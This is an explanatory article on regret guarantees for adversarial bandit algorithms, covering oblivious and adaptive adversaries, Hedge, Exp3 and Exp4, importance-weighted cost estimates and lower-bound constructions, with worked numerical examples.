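# Why regret guarantees against adaptive adversaries matter for bandit algorithms that play repeated games

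## What is regret, and what kinds of opponent can a bandit algorithm face?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an algorithm picks one action from the same list in every round and learns the loss from that action but not from the others. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler in front of a row of machines has to find a good one while paying for every pull. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), clinical trials were the first motivation for the problem, because a doctor must decide which treatment the next patient gets. Websites now use bandit algorithms to choose headlines and advertisements, and shops use them to set prices.

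A bandit algorithm cannot match someone who knew all the costs in advance, so theorists judge it by its regret, the gap between its total cost and that of the best single action. A regret guarantee is a proof that this gap stays small. The costs may be unaffected by the algorithm's actions, or they may depend on its earlier ones. A guarantee that covers costs that depend on earlier actions is stronger. It is needed for certain proofs about costs that the algorithm cannot affect, and for repeated games in which a bandit algorithm makes one player's moves while the other players adjust to them.

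### The protocol

There are $K$ actions (the literature also calls them arms) and $T$ rounds, and the algorithm knows both numbers. Round $t$ runs as follows.

1. The adversary sets a cost $c_t(a)$ between 0 and 1 for every action $a$.
2. The algorithm, which has not seen these costs, chooses an action $a_t$, usually by a random draw.
3. The algorithm pays $c_t(a_t)$.
4. The algorithm receives feedback.

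In the bandit literature, an "adversary" is whatever sets the costs. It can be a rival, the weather or a crowd of customers, and it need not be hostile. Many papers use rewards instead of costs, which changes little, since a reward of $r$ is a cost of $1-r$.

With full feedback, the algorithm sees the costs of all $K$ actions after each round. With bandit feedback, it sees only the cost of the action it chose. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) illustrates the difference with an investor and a news site. The investor puts one dollar into one stock each morning and can see every stock's price in the evening. The news site shows a visitor one headline and learns whether the visitor clicked on it, but not whether they would have clicked on another. Bandit feedback therefore forces an algorithm to explore, because if it always plays action 1, it will never discover that action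 2 has a lower cost.

Having to explore increases regret. Audibert and Bubeck (2010), in *Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring*, compare the known rates: the best achievable regret grows like $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ with full feedback and at least like $\sqrt{TK}$ with bandit feedback. With 100 actions, $\sqrt{\ln K}$ is about 2.1 and $\sqrt{K}$ is 10.

### Three kinds of adversary

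The classical bandit model, which Herbert Robbins formulated in 1952, draws each action's payoffs independently from a fixed probability distribution. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, dropped that assumption. Their motivating example was a sender who repeatedly picks a route for data packets through a network. The delays on each route are unlikely to follow one stable distribution and may be hard to model. So they assumed only that the rewards lie in a bounded range, and sought guarantees that hold for any such rewards. Once the rewards can be arbitrary, it matters what they may depend on.

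A *deterministic oblivious adversary* fixes the whole table of costs, $T$ rows by $K$ columns, before the first round. For example, a courier might choose among several roads each morning in a city that has already scheduled its road works for the year. The schedule fixes the delay on every road for every day, regardless of which roads the courier takes.

A *randomised oblivious adversary* fixes a probability distribution over such tables and draws one table from it, without regard to the algorithm's choices. Robbins's model is the special case in which each round's costs are drawn independently from the same distribution. For example, visitors reach a news site one after another, and each clicks on a given headline with the same unknown probability. In general, the costs in different rounds can depend on each other, because the adversary draws the whole table at once.

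An *adaptive adversary* may let the costs in round $t$ depend on the algorithm's earlier choices:

$$c_t(a) = f_t(a;\, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}),$$

where the adversary may also use randomness of its own. Slivkins's example is a shop whose pricing algorithm offers a discount on a new product. Many people buy it, come to like it and tell their friends, and later customers are willing to pay full price. The algorithm's early choices have changed the costs it faces afterwards. Other names for this adversary, according to *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013), are "nonoblivious" and "reactive".

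The formula deliberately omits the current choice $a_t$, because the adversary must set the round's losses without seeing it. *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni, 2026) calls such an adversary "adaptive non-anticipating". It may know the whole history, and even the probabilities with which the algorithm is about to choose, but not the outcome of the draw. Without this restriction, every algorithm could be forced to have regret that grows linearly in $T$. An adversary that saw $a_t$ first could assign a loss of 1 to the chosen action and 0 to all the others in every round, giving the algorithm a total loss of $T$. At least one of the $K$ actions would be chosen at most $T/K$ times, so its total loss would be at most $T/K$, and the regret would be at least $T - T/K$.

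Each kind of adversary is a special case of the next. A fixed table is a random table whose distribution puts all its probability on one table, and a random table is an adaptive adversary whose $f_t$ ignores the history. So a guarantee against adaptive adversaries holds against all three.

### Regret and the best-observed arm

After $T$ rounds, the regret is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t(a_t) \;-\; \min_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t(a).$$

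The first sum is the algorithm's total cost. The second term is the total cost of the best-observed arm, the single action with the lowest total under the costs that actually occurred. An algorithm has low regret if $R(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$. Its average regret per round then tends to zero, so in the long run its average cost per round is hardly higher than that of the best-observed arm.

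Regret compares the algorithm with the best fixed action, a standard modest enough to be achievable. Auer and colleagues point out that if the comparison is instead with sequences of actions that can change every round, no algorithm can keep the gap small for every sequence and every assignment of rewards. Regret against a fixed action can even be negative, when an algorithm switches between actions at the right moments and beats every fixed one.

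Against a fixed table of costs, the best-observed arm is the one whose column has the lowest total. An adaptive adversary fills in the table as the game goes on, so different play could have produced a different table. In a stylised version of the discount example, a shop serves 100 customers. Offering the discount always costs 0.5 in lost revenue. Charging full price costs 1, because nobody buys, until the shop has offered the discount 20 times, after which it costs 0. A shop that discounts for 20 rounds and then charges full price pays 10 in total. In the resulting table, the full-price column adds up to 20 and the discount column to 50, so full price is the best-observed arm and the shop's regret is 10 minus 20, or −10. But a shop that had charged full price from the start would have paid 100, not 20. Regret is calculated from the costs that occurred and doesn't account for how customers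 would have reacted to different prices. According to *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012), regret has a simple and intuitive meaning when the adversary is oblivious, but whether the best-observed arm is the right benchmark against an adaptive adversary is a serious question.

### Pseudo-regret and the hidden coin

Regret varies from run to run, because the algorithm draws its actions at random and the adversary may draw its costs at random too. A theorem needs an average, and there are two ways to take one. *Expected regret* is the mean of $R(T)$. It compares the algorithm, in each run, with the action that turned out best in that run. *Pseudo-regret* takes the averages first and looks for the best action afterwards:

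$$\bar R(T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t(a_t)\Big] \;-\; \min_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t(a)\Big].$$

Slivkins describes the two benchmarks as the best arm in hindsight and the best arm in foresight, which is the arm someone would pick if they knew the distribution of the costs but not the outcome. Pseudo-regret never exceeds expected regret, because the average of the arms' minimum total cost is never larger than the minimum of their average total costs.

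The two can differ greatly. Suppose the adversary tosses a fair coin before the first round and hides the result. On heads, action A costs 0 and action B costs 1 in all 100 rounds; on tails, the costs are swapped. This is a randomised oblivious adversary. The player ignores all feedback and picks A or B uniformly at random in every round.

| | Total cost of A | Total cost of B | Player's expected total | Total of best-observed arm |
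|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Tails | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Before the game starts, A and B are equally good, each with an expected total loss of 50. The player's expected total loss is also 50, so the pseudo-regret is 0, even though the player learns nothing in 100 rounds. In hindsight, one action had zero loss in every round, so the expected regret is 50, half the number of rounds.

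A player who did learn would try A once, keep playing it if its loss was 0, and otherwise switch to B permanently. That player's expected total loss is 0.5, so the expected regret is 0.5 and the pseudo-regret is −49.5.

The gap between pseudo-regret and expected regret is smaller when costs are independent. Suppose two actions each cost 0 or 1 in every round, decided by separate fair coin tosses. Over 100 rounds, any player has an expected total cost of 50, and so does each fixed action, so the pseudo-regret is 0. But the luckier action's total cost averages about 47.2, so the expected regret is about 2.8 however the player chooses. This effect of luck grows like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prefer pseudo-regret for independent payoffs because good algorithms can keep it logarithmic in $T$, while random fluctuations make a comparable bound on expected regret impossible.

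For a single fixed table, the two measures are equal because the costs are not random. The lecture notes *Bandit theory, part I* extend this equality to every oblivious adversary, but the hidden coin is a counterexample. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain that if an algorithm's pseudo-regret stays below some bound on *every* fixed table, its expected regret stays below the same bound against every randomised oblivious adversary. This follows because the bound applies to whichever table the adversary draws, where the two measures are equal, and so also holds on average over the draws. The hidden coin does not contradict this result, because the random player has no such guarantee and its pseudo-regret on the heads table is 50. The argument requires a table that does not depend on the algorithm's choices, so it does not apply to adaptive adversaries.

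### Why the algorithm must randomise

A deterministic algorithm, one that always makes the same choice after the same history, cannot guarantee low regret even against a fixed table. Anyone who knows the algorithm can work out its choice in round 1, then write a 1 in that cell of the table and 0 in the rest of the row. That row determines the algorithm's choice in round 2, so the same step can be repeated through round $T$. The algorithm then has a loss of 1 in every round. The $T$ ones are spread over $K$ columns, so some column has at most $T/K$ of them, and the regret is at least $T - T/K$.

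A sensible-looking rule is to always play the action with the lowest total loss so far, choosing action 1 in a tie. Suppose there are two actions, and in each round the one the rule picks has a loss of 1 and the other has a loss of 0. The rule then alternates between the two actions, and after 100 rounds its total loss is 100, while each action on its own has a total loss of 50. Tossing a fair coin in every round would give an expected total loss of only 50 on the same sequence of losses.

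If the algorithm is deterministic, the adversary can predict its current choice before setting the costs, even though the protocol hides that choice. Drawing the choice at random prevents this. As Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note, the distinction between oblivious and adaptive adversaries therefore matters only for randomised algorithms. Against a deterministic algorithm, an adversary who fixes the table of costs in advance can do as much damage as one who reacts to the algorithm's choices.

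But randomness alone is not enough, as the coin-tossing player and the hidden coin show. The algorithm also has to learn from the costs while staying unpredictable.

### Hedge

The standard way to do both under full feedback is an algorithm called Hedge. Freund and Schapire introduced it in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (1996), adapting an earlier weighting rule by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. In Slivkins's version, Hedge keeps a weight $w_t(a)$ for each action, starting at 1, and has one parameter $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1/2. In each round it

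1. chooses action $a$ with probability $p_t(a) = w_t(a) / \sum_{a'} w_t(a')$;
2. observes the costs of all actions;
3. updates every weight: $w_{t+1}(a) = w_t(a)\,(1-\epsilon)^{c_t(a)}$.

An action's weight is thus $(1-\epsilon)$ raised to the power of its total cost so far. Actions that have been expensive become unlikely, but none ever reaches probability zero. With a small $\epsilon$ Hedge learns slowly, and with a large one it commits itself too early, which makes it nearly as predictable as a deterministic rule. The choice $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln K / T}$ balances the two dangers and gives

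$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] < 2\sqrt{T \ln K}.$$

The bound applies to expected regret, measured against the best-observed arm, and holds against adaptive adversaries. It assumes that costs never exceed 1 and that $T$ is known in advance. The proof tracks the total weight from round to round and does not depend on how the costs arose.

With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 303, or 0.03 per round. With a million rounds it is about 3,035, or 0.003 per round. For the hidden coin, with two actions and 100 rounds, $\epsilon$ is about 0.083. Hedge picks the higher-cost action with probability one half in the first round, about 31% in the tenth and 1.4% in the fiftieth. Its expected total cost, which here equals its expected regret, is about 8.2. That is below the bound of 16.7, and the player who chose at random had 50.

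No algorithm can improve on the rate $\sqrt{T\ln K}$. Slivkins derives this by using independent fair coins again, now with $K$ actions. Every algorithm has an expected loss of $T/2$, while the best of the $K$ actions has a total loss below $T/2$ by an amount of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$.

### Why study regret against adaptive adversaries?

Slivkins acknowledges that a guarantee relative to the best-observed arm is not always satisfactory, because which arm is best may depend on what the algorithm did. But he gives four reasons to study such guarantees.

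When the algorithm's choices have little effect on the best arm's total cost, the benchmark is close to the cost the algorithm would have incurred by playing that arm throughout. For example, a small investor's purchases hardly move the stock market, so prices would have been much the same if the investor had bought one stock throughout.

Guarantees against adaptive adversaries also help prove results about oblivious adversaries. A bandit algorithm can run Hedge as a component and feed it estimates of the costs it did not see. Those estimates depend on the algorithm's earlier actions, so Hedge faces an adaptive adversary even when the true costs are fixed in advance.

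When a bandit algorithm plays a repeated game, its opponent sees its past moves and can respond to them, which makes the opponent an adaptive adversary by definition. Alfredo Baños studied repeated play of an unknown game, in which a player observes only its own payoff, in 1968, before the bandit literature in computer science began. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi identify his problem as the adversarial bandit problem with an adaptive adversary. They also observe that regret and equilibrium use a similar comparison. In equilibrium, a player has no reason to change its behaviour provided the opponent does not react to the change, and regret also holds the opponent's behaviour fixed.

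The last reason to seek guarantees against adaptive adversaries is that they often follow from the analysis of oblivious adversaries with very little extra work. For Hedge, one proof covers all three kinds of adversary. Sometimes, however, the guarantee against adaptive adversaries has to be weaker. Bacchiocchi and colleagues proved in 2026 that this is true under bandit feedback, though the difference is modest. For large enough $K$ and $T$, some adaptive adversary can force any given algorithm to have expected regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$, whereas Audibert and Bubeck had achieved $\sqrt{KT}$ against oblivious ones. Privacy requirements can make the difference drastic. *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (2025) studies algorithms whose choices must reveal almost nothing about any single round's costs. If the requirement is strict enough, an adaptive adversary can force regret that grows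 in proportion to $T$, while low regret remains possible against an oblivious one.

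## Why do proofs about fixed costs need guarantees against adaptive adversaries?

A bandit algorithm can run Hedge on estimates of the costs it did not see. These estimates depend on the algorithm's earlier draws, even if a deterministic oblivious adversary fixed every true cost before the first round. A proof about fixed costs therefore relies on a guarantee for Hedge that also holds when costs depend on earlier draws.

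### Fake costs

Suppose a fixed table holds the true costs $c_t(a)$, all between 0 and 1. At the start of round $t$, Hedge assigns a probability $p_t(a)$ to each action. The bandit algorithm draws $a_t$ with these probabilities, pays $c_t(a_t)$, and passes the following *fake costs* to Hedge:

$$\hat c_t(a) = \begin{cases} c_t(a)/p_t(a) & \text{if } a = a_t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the algorithm draws an action with probability 0.2, it sees that action's cost in only about one round in five. To make up for the other rounds, it multiplies each cost it observes by five. An action that costs 0.6 then has a fake cost of 3 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8, which averages 0.6. This trick, called importance weighting, is also useful in reinforcement learning and causal inference (Krishnamurthy, 2017, *Lecture 17*).

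The same calculation works for every action and every history. After the first $t-1$ rounds, $p_t(a)$ is a known number, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat c_t(a) \mid \text{first } t-1 \text{ rounds}\big] = p_t(a)\cdot\frac{c_t(a)}{p_t(a)} + \big(1-p_t(a)\big)\cdot 0 = c_t(a).$$

The fake costs are therefore unbiased estimates of the true costs, given any history. Being right only on average over all histories would not be enough, because the estimate for an action could then be too low in exactly the runs where Hedge gives that action a high probability, and too high in the others.

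### How regret on fake costs bounds true regret

Hedge's regret on the fake costs, or *fake regret*, is

$$\hat R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a} p_t(a)\,\hat c_t(a) \;-\; \min_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat c_t(a).$$

The first term sums Hedge's average fake cost in each round, weighted by Hedge's own probabilities. Only the drawn action can have a nonzero fake cost, so the average in round $t$ is $p_t(a_t)\cdot c_t(a_t)/p_t(a_t) = c_t(a_t)$. The first term therefore equals the bandit algorithm's total true cost in every run.

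The second term is the lowest total fake cost of any action. The average of a minimum is never larger than the minimum of the averages, and the fake costs are unbiased, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a \sum_t \hat c_t(a)\Big] \;\le\; \min_a \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat c_t(a)\Big] \;=\; \min_a \sum_t c_t(a).$$

The right-hand side is the total true cost of the best-observed arm. Combining the two terms gives $\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \le \mathbb{E}[\hat R(T)]$, so any bound on the expected fake regret also bounds the expected true regret.

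Only the final equality requires the table of true costs to be fixed. If the true costs reacted to the algorithm, the right-hand side would be the lowest *expected* total cost of any action. That is the benchmark for pseudo-regret, so the argument would bound only pseudo-regret.

The analysis must measure Hedge's cost as the average fake cost under $p_t$, not the fake cost of the action drawn. The fake costs in round $t$ depend on $a_t$, which an adaptive adversary is not allowed to see before it sets that round's costs. If two actions have probability 0.5 each and true costs 1 and 0, the fake cost of the drawn action is 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1, twice the algorithm's expected true cost. Averaging under $p_t$ removes the problem, and Hedge's bound, proved below, is on this average.

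### Why the fake costs react

Suppose Hedge runs on two actions with parameter $\epsilon = 0.1$, and the true costs in the first round are 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. Both actions start with probability 0.5. If the algorithm draws action 1, that action's fake cost is $1/0.5 = 2$, its weight falls to $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and its next probability is $0.81/1.81$, or about 0.448. If the algorithm draws action 2, it observes a cost of 0, both fake costs are 0, and the probabilities stay at 0.5. Now suppose that action 1 costs 1 again in the second round and the algorithm draws it.

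| Draw in round 1 | Fake cost of action 1 in round 1 | Probability of action 1 in round 2 | Fake cost of action 1 if drawn in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 2 | 0.448 | 2.23 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

The true cost of action 1 in round two is 1 in both rows, but its fake cost depends on the first draw, and this effect accumulates over rounds. If the algorithm draws action 1 in both rounds, the probability of drawing it again falls to about 0.39, and a third draw at a true cost of 1 produces a fake cost of about 2.56.

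The algorithm's earlier draws determine $p_t$, which determines how large a fake cost can be, so Hedge faces an adaptive adversary. A guarantee for cost tables fixed before the first round therefore does not directly apply. To replace Hedge with another full-feedback algorithm, one would need a guarantee for that algorithm against adaptive adversaries.

Fake costs can also be large. An action with probability 0.01 and a true cost of 1 has a fake cost of 100 when the algorithm draws it. Hedge's bound of $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$ requires costs of at most 1, so it does not apply here. The reduction needs a bound that holds for costs that are both reactive and large.

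### A bound for every sequence of costs

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, proves such a bound by tracking the total weight from round to round. The weights are easiest to write with a parameter $\eta > 0$, so that each round multiplies an action's weight by $e^{-\eta c_t(a)}$. This is the same algorithm as before, with $\eta = -\ln(1-\epsilon)$. For example, $\epsilon = 0.1$ gives $\eta \approx 0.105$.

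Let $c_t(a)$ be any non-negative numbers, and let $W_t$ be the sum of all weights before round $t$, so that $W_1 = K$. Define

$$F_t = \sum_a p_t(a)\,c_t(a), \qquad G_t = \sum_a p_t(a)\,c_t(a)^2.$$

$F_t$ is Hedge's average cost in round $t$, and $G_t$ is the average squared cost, both under Hedge's own probabilities. Since $p_t(a)$ is the action's share of the total weight, one round changes the total by the factor

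$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \sum_a p_t(a)\,e^{-\eta c_t(a)} \;\le\; 1 - \eta F_t + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2} G_t \;\le\; e^{-\eta F_t + \eta^2 G_t/2}.$$

The first inequality uses $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$, which holds for every $x \ge 0$. The second uses $1 + x \le e^x$. Multiplying these factors over all rounds gives an upper bound on the final weight:

$$W_{T+1} \;\le\; K\,e^{-\eta \sum_t F_t + (\eta^2/2) \sum_t G_t}.$$

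The final total is also at least as large as the weight of any single action. The action with the lowest total cost has weight $e^{-\eta \min_a \sum_t c_t(a)}$. Combining the two bounds, taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T F_t - \min_a \sum_{t=1}^T c_t(a) \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^T G_t.$$

If Hedge's average cost is high in many rounds, the total weight shrinks quickly. But the total cannot shrink below the weight of the best action, so that action must have had a high total cost too.

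The proof does not average over runs or assume anything about where the costs came from, so the bound holds on every sequence of non-negative costs. It therefore holds in every run, even if an adversary chose each round's costs after seeing the earlier draws, and so it also holds on average over runs. For costs between 0 and 1, $G_t$ is at most 1, and the choice $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln K/T}$ makes the right-hand side $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds this is about 215, compared with 303 from the simpler bound of $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$.

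The term with the squared costs makes this a *second-order* bound. For costs between 0 and 1, Seldin halves the bound to $\sqrt{T\ln K/2}$ using an inequality called Hoeffding's lemma. But the lemma depends on the range of the costs, and the range of a fake cost is as large as $1/p_t(a)$. Unlike the range, the squared-cost term accounts for how rarely a large fake cost occurs.

### Exp3

The algorithm that runs Hedge on fake costs is called Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Auer and colleagues introduced it, and Seldin gives a simplified version with a short proof. All fake costs are non-negative, so Hedge's bound applies to them. The only remaining task is to find the average size of the squared-cost term, which for fake costs is

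$$\hat G_t = \sum_a p_t(a)\,\hat c_t(a)^2 = p_t(a_t)\cdot\frac{c_t(a_t)^2}{p_t(a_t)^2} = \frac{c_t(a_t)^2}{p_t(a_t)}.$$

This can be huge when the algorithm draws an unlikely action, but unlikely actions rarely come up. Averaging over the draw gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat G_t \mid \text{first } t-1 \text{ rounds}\big] = \sum_a p_t(a)\cdot\frac{c_t(a)^2}{p_t(a)} = \sum_a c_t(a)^2 \;\le\; K.$$

For example, an action with probability 0.01 and a true cost of 1 has a squared fake cost of 10,000 when drawn. Hedge's probability of 0.01 reduces this to 100, and the draw happens only one time in a hundred, so the action contributes 1 to the average. Seldin calls this step "the bandit magic". The expected regret is then at most

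$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}KT,$$

and $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$ gives $\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \le \sqrt{2KT\ln K}$.

With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 679, or 0.068 per round. Hedge's bound under full feedback was 215. The bandit bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, about 3.2 here, because the algorithm sees one cost per round instead of ten. Krishnamurthy observes that the same reduction easily converts any full-feedback algorithm whose regret bound contains the squared costs weighted by its own probabilities into a bandit algorithm.

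The original Exp3 worked with rewards and, with a small probability $\gamma$ in each round, drew an action uniformly at random. Its proof needed this extra exploration because rewards make the weights grow, and the matching inequality, $e^x \le 1 + x + (e-2)x^2$, holds only for $x \le 1$. Uniform exploration keeps every action's probability at least $\gamma/K$, so no fake reward exceeds $K/\gamma$. With costs, the weights shrink and the inequality for costs holds for all $x \ge 0$, so the exploration is unnecessary. The original guarantee was $2.63\sqrt{KT\ln K}$, about 1,262 in the same example.

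### Expert advice: Exp4

The same method can solve a harder problem, in which $N$ experts each recommend one of the $K$ actions in every round. An expert might be a person, or a rule such as "show sports headlines to visitors who arrive in the evening". The algorithm sees all the recommendations before it chooses, and its regret is now its total cost minus that of the best expert. The true costs are still fixed in advance, and so are the recommendations.

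One could treat each expert as an action and run Exp3 on all of them, but the regret bound would then grow like $\sqrt{N}$. Auer and colleagues avoided this with Exp4, which adds "using expert advice" to the name. Exp4 runs Hedge over the experts. In each round, it

1. draws an expert with Hedge's probabilities;
2. follows that expert's recommendation with probability $1-\gamma$, and otherwise picks one of the $K$ actions uniformly at random;
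3. divides the observed cost by the total probability with which it would have chosen that action, by whatever route;
4. gives this fake cost to every expert who recommended the action, and a fake cost of 0 to all other experts.

One observation therefore updates every expert who gave the same advice. The fake costs are again unbiased, and following Hedge's expert only with probability $1-\gamma$ adds at most $\gamma T$ to the total cost. The expected regret of Exp4 is therefore at most the expected fake regret of Hedge plus $\gamma T$.

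A crude analysis uses only the size of the fake costs. Every action has probability at least $\gamma/K$, so no fake cost exceeds $K/\gamma$, and the squared-cost term is at most $(K/\gamma)^2$. Hedge's bound, with $\eta$ chosen to suit, then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \;\le\; \frac{K}{\gamma}\sqrt{2T\ln N} + \gamma T.$$

More exploration makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Their sum is smallest when $\gamma$ is proportional to $K^{1/2}(\ln N)^{1/4}\,T^{-1/4}$, which gives regret of order $T^{3/4}K^{1/2}(\ln N)^{1/4}$. This regret is sublinear in $T$, but the average regret per round falls slowly.

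The improved analysis replaces the largest possible squared fake cost by its average. Take $\gamma = 0$, and let $p_t(a)$ be the total probability that Hedge gives to the experts who recommend action $a$. Only the experts who recommended the chosen action $a_t$ have a fake cost other than 0, and together they have probability $p_t(a_t)$. So

$$\hat G_t = p_t(a_t)\cdot\frac{c_t(a_t)^2}{p_t(a_t)^2} \;\le\; \frac{1}{p_t(a_t)},$$

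exactly as in Exp3, and the average of $1/p_t(a_t)$ over the draw is at most $K$. The number of experts does not appear in this step, because it groups experts by the action they recommend. Exploration is not needed either, since Hedge never gives any expert a probability of zero. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \;\le\; \sqrt{2KT\ln N}.$$

With 10 actions, 1,000 experts and a million rounds, the crude bound is about 386,000, which is not much use when the regret can be at most a million. Its algorithm also has to explore at random in nearly a fifth of the rounds. The improved bound is about 11,750, or 0.012 per round, while treating the 1,000 experts as separate actions in Exp3 would give about 117,500. Because the improved bound depends on the number of experts only through a logarithm, going from a thousand experts to a million increases it by a factor of only $\sqrt 2$.

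Both analyses use Hedge's guarantee on costs that react to its choices. They differ only in how they measure the size of the costs.

### Online routing: a case where the fake costs do not react

The fake costs depend on the history because computing them involves dividing by $p_t(a)$, which changes with the history. If the algorithm explores at a fixed rate and learns only from its exploration, the fake costs do not depend on the history.

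In *online routing*, a sender picks a path from one point of a network to another in every round. The network has $d$ links, or edges, and each edge has a delay between 0 and 1 in each round, fixed in advance. The cost of a path is the sum of its edges' delays, and the sender sees the delay on each edge of the path it used. There can be up to $2^d$ paths, so treating each path as a separate action in Exp3 would make the regret bound exponential in $d$.

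The algorithm instead estimates costs edge by edge. With probability $1-\gamma$ it follows the path that Hedge recommends. With probability $\gamma$ it explores by picking one edge uniformly at random and taking some path that contains it. If exploration picks edge $e$, the fake cost of $e$ is its delay divided by $\gamma/d$, the probability of exploring and picking $e$. All other edges have a fake cost of 0, and a path's fake cost is the sum over its edges. The estimates are unbiased because dividing by this probability cancels it in expectation.

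The algorithm decides when to explore, and which edge to explore, by coin tosses that are independent of Hedge's earlier choices, so all the tosses could be made before the first round. Together with the fixed delays, they would determine the whole table of fake costs. Hedge therefore faces a randomised oblivious adversary, and a guarantee against such adversaries is enough.

In the earlier example with two actions, suppose the algorithm explores with probability 0.1, choosing either action with equal probability. Whenever exploration picks an action with a true cost of 1, the fake cost is $1/0.05 = 20$. In round two, the fake cost of action 1 is therefore 20 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, whatever the algorithm drew in round one. With Exp3, the nonzero value was 2.23 or 2, depending on the first draw.

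However, the algorithm discards what it observes in all the other rounds. Its regret is at most of order $d^{3/2}\,T^{3/4}$, while other algorithms for the problem achieve order $\sqrt T$ for a fixed network. One could also divide each observed delay by the probability that the chosen path contains that edge. This uses every observation and works somewhat better in practice, but the fake costs then depend on the history again, because that probability does. Computing the probability by brute force also requires going through every path.

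With independent exploration, the algorithm doesn't need Hedge's probabilities, so it can replace Hedge with a much faster method. Hedge has to keep a weight for each path, and with 50 edges there could be about $10^{15}$ paths. *Follow the Perturbed Leader*, which James Hannan proposed in 1957, draws a random number for each edge before the first round. In each round, it adds these numbers to the edges' total delays and finds the shortest path with a single calculation. Its standard guarantee is for oblivious adversaries, which is enough here.

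### Costs that drift

Guarantees against adaptive adversaries also help with fixed costs that are not confined to a known narrow range. Suppose a firm hires one of several hauliers each week, and fuel prices push all the quotes from 1,000 to 1,400 over a few years. The quotes never differ by more than 50 in any week, and no haulier changes its quote by more than 10 from one week to the next. Rescaling the costs by their full range would make the regret bound proportional to about 400, although the firm can never lose more than 50 in a week by choosing badly.

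*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* solves this problem for a bandit player who faces an oblivious adversary. Let $C$ be the largest gap between two actions' costs in the same round, and $D$ the largest change in one action's cost between consecutive rounds. The player subtracts the cost it paid in the previous round from the cost it pays now, and rescales the difference:

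$$c'_t(a) = \frac{c_t(a) - c_{t-1}(a_{t-1})}{2(C+D)} + \frac12.$$

The difference in the numerator is at most $C + D$ in either direction, so the modified cost lies between 0 and 1. In the haulage example, the divisor is 120. The player can calculate the modified cost with bandit feedback because it has observed both costs in the numerator.

In each round, the modification subtracts the same number from every action's cost, so the gaps between actions change only by the rescaling. The player's regret on the true costs is therefore $2(C+D)$ times its regret on the modified costs. But the number subtracted depends on the player's previous choice, $a_{t-1}$, so the modified costs are adaptive even though the true ones are fixed. The proof applies the regret bound of Exp3.P, a variant of Exp3, which holds against adaptive adversaries. If the drift $D$ grows no faster than $\sqrt{\ln T}$, the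 regret on the true costs is of order $C\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

Swap regret is a stronger notion of regret that matters in games with many players. The standard construction for keeping it low also gives its component algorithms costs that depend on their past behaviour.

### Lower bounds from random tables

A lower bound shows that no algorithm can achieve regret below a certain level, and it is a stronger result if it holds for a weaker adversary. If a fixed table of costs forces high regret on an algorithm, an adaptive adversary can force the same regret by using that table. Bad tables are hard to construct directly because they have to be tailored to the algorithm. It is easier to draw a table at random and calculate the average regret.

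Suppose an algorithm's expected regret, averaged over a random choice of tables, is at least $r$. An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so at least one table in the distribution gives the algorithm an expected regret of at least $r$. This works because a randomised oblivious adversary draws the table independently of the algorithm's choices, so one can fix the table first and then average over the algorithm's draws.

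Every algorithm has a bad table, but which table is bad depends on the algorithm, because an algorithm that always plays the best column of a given table has no regret on that table. Drawing the table at random lets a proof cover all algorithms at once, without identifying the bad table for each.

For example, if independent fair coin tosses set the costs of two actions over 100 rounds, every algorithm has a pseudo-regret of 0 and an expected regret of about 2.8. For each algorithm, there is therefore a fixed table of zeros and ones on which its expected regret is at least that large. Pseudo-regret and expected regret are equal on a fixed table, so its pseudo-regret there is also at least that large.

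Auer and colleagues used this method for bandit feedback. Their distribution picks one good action at random. The good action gives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$, and every other action does so with probability $1/2$. Telling these two probabilities apart takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations of the same action. Over $T$ rounds, an algorithm can observe each of the $K$ actions only about $T/K$ times on average. If $\varepsilon$ is a small multiple of $\sqrt{K/T}$, that is too few observations to find the good action reliably. The algorithm then loses about $\varepsilon$ in most rounds, which adds up to order $\sqrt{KT}$. Their exact lower bound on expected regret is $\frac{1}{20}\min\{\sqrt{KT},\,T\}$.

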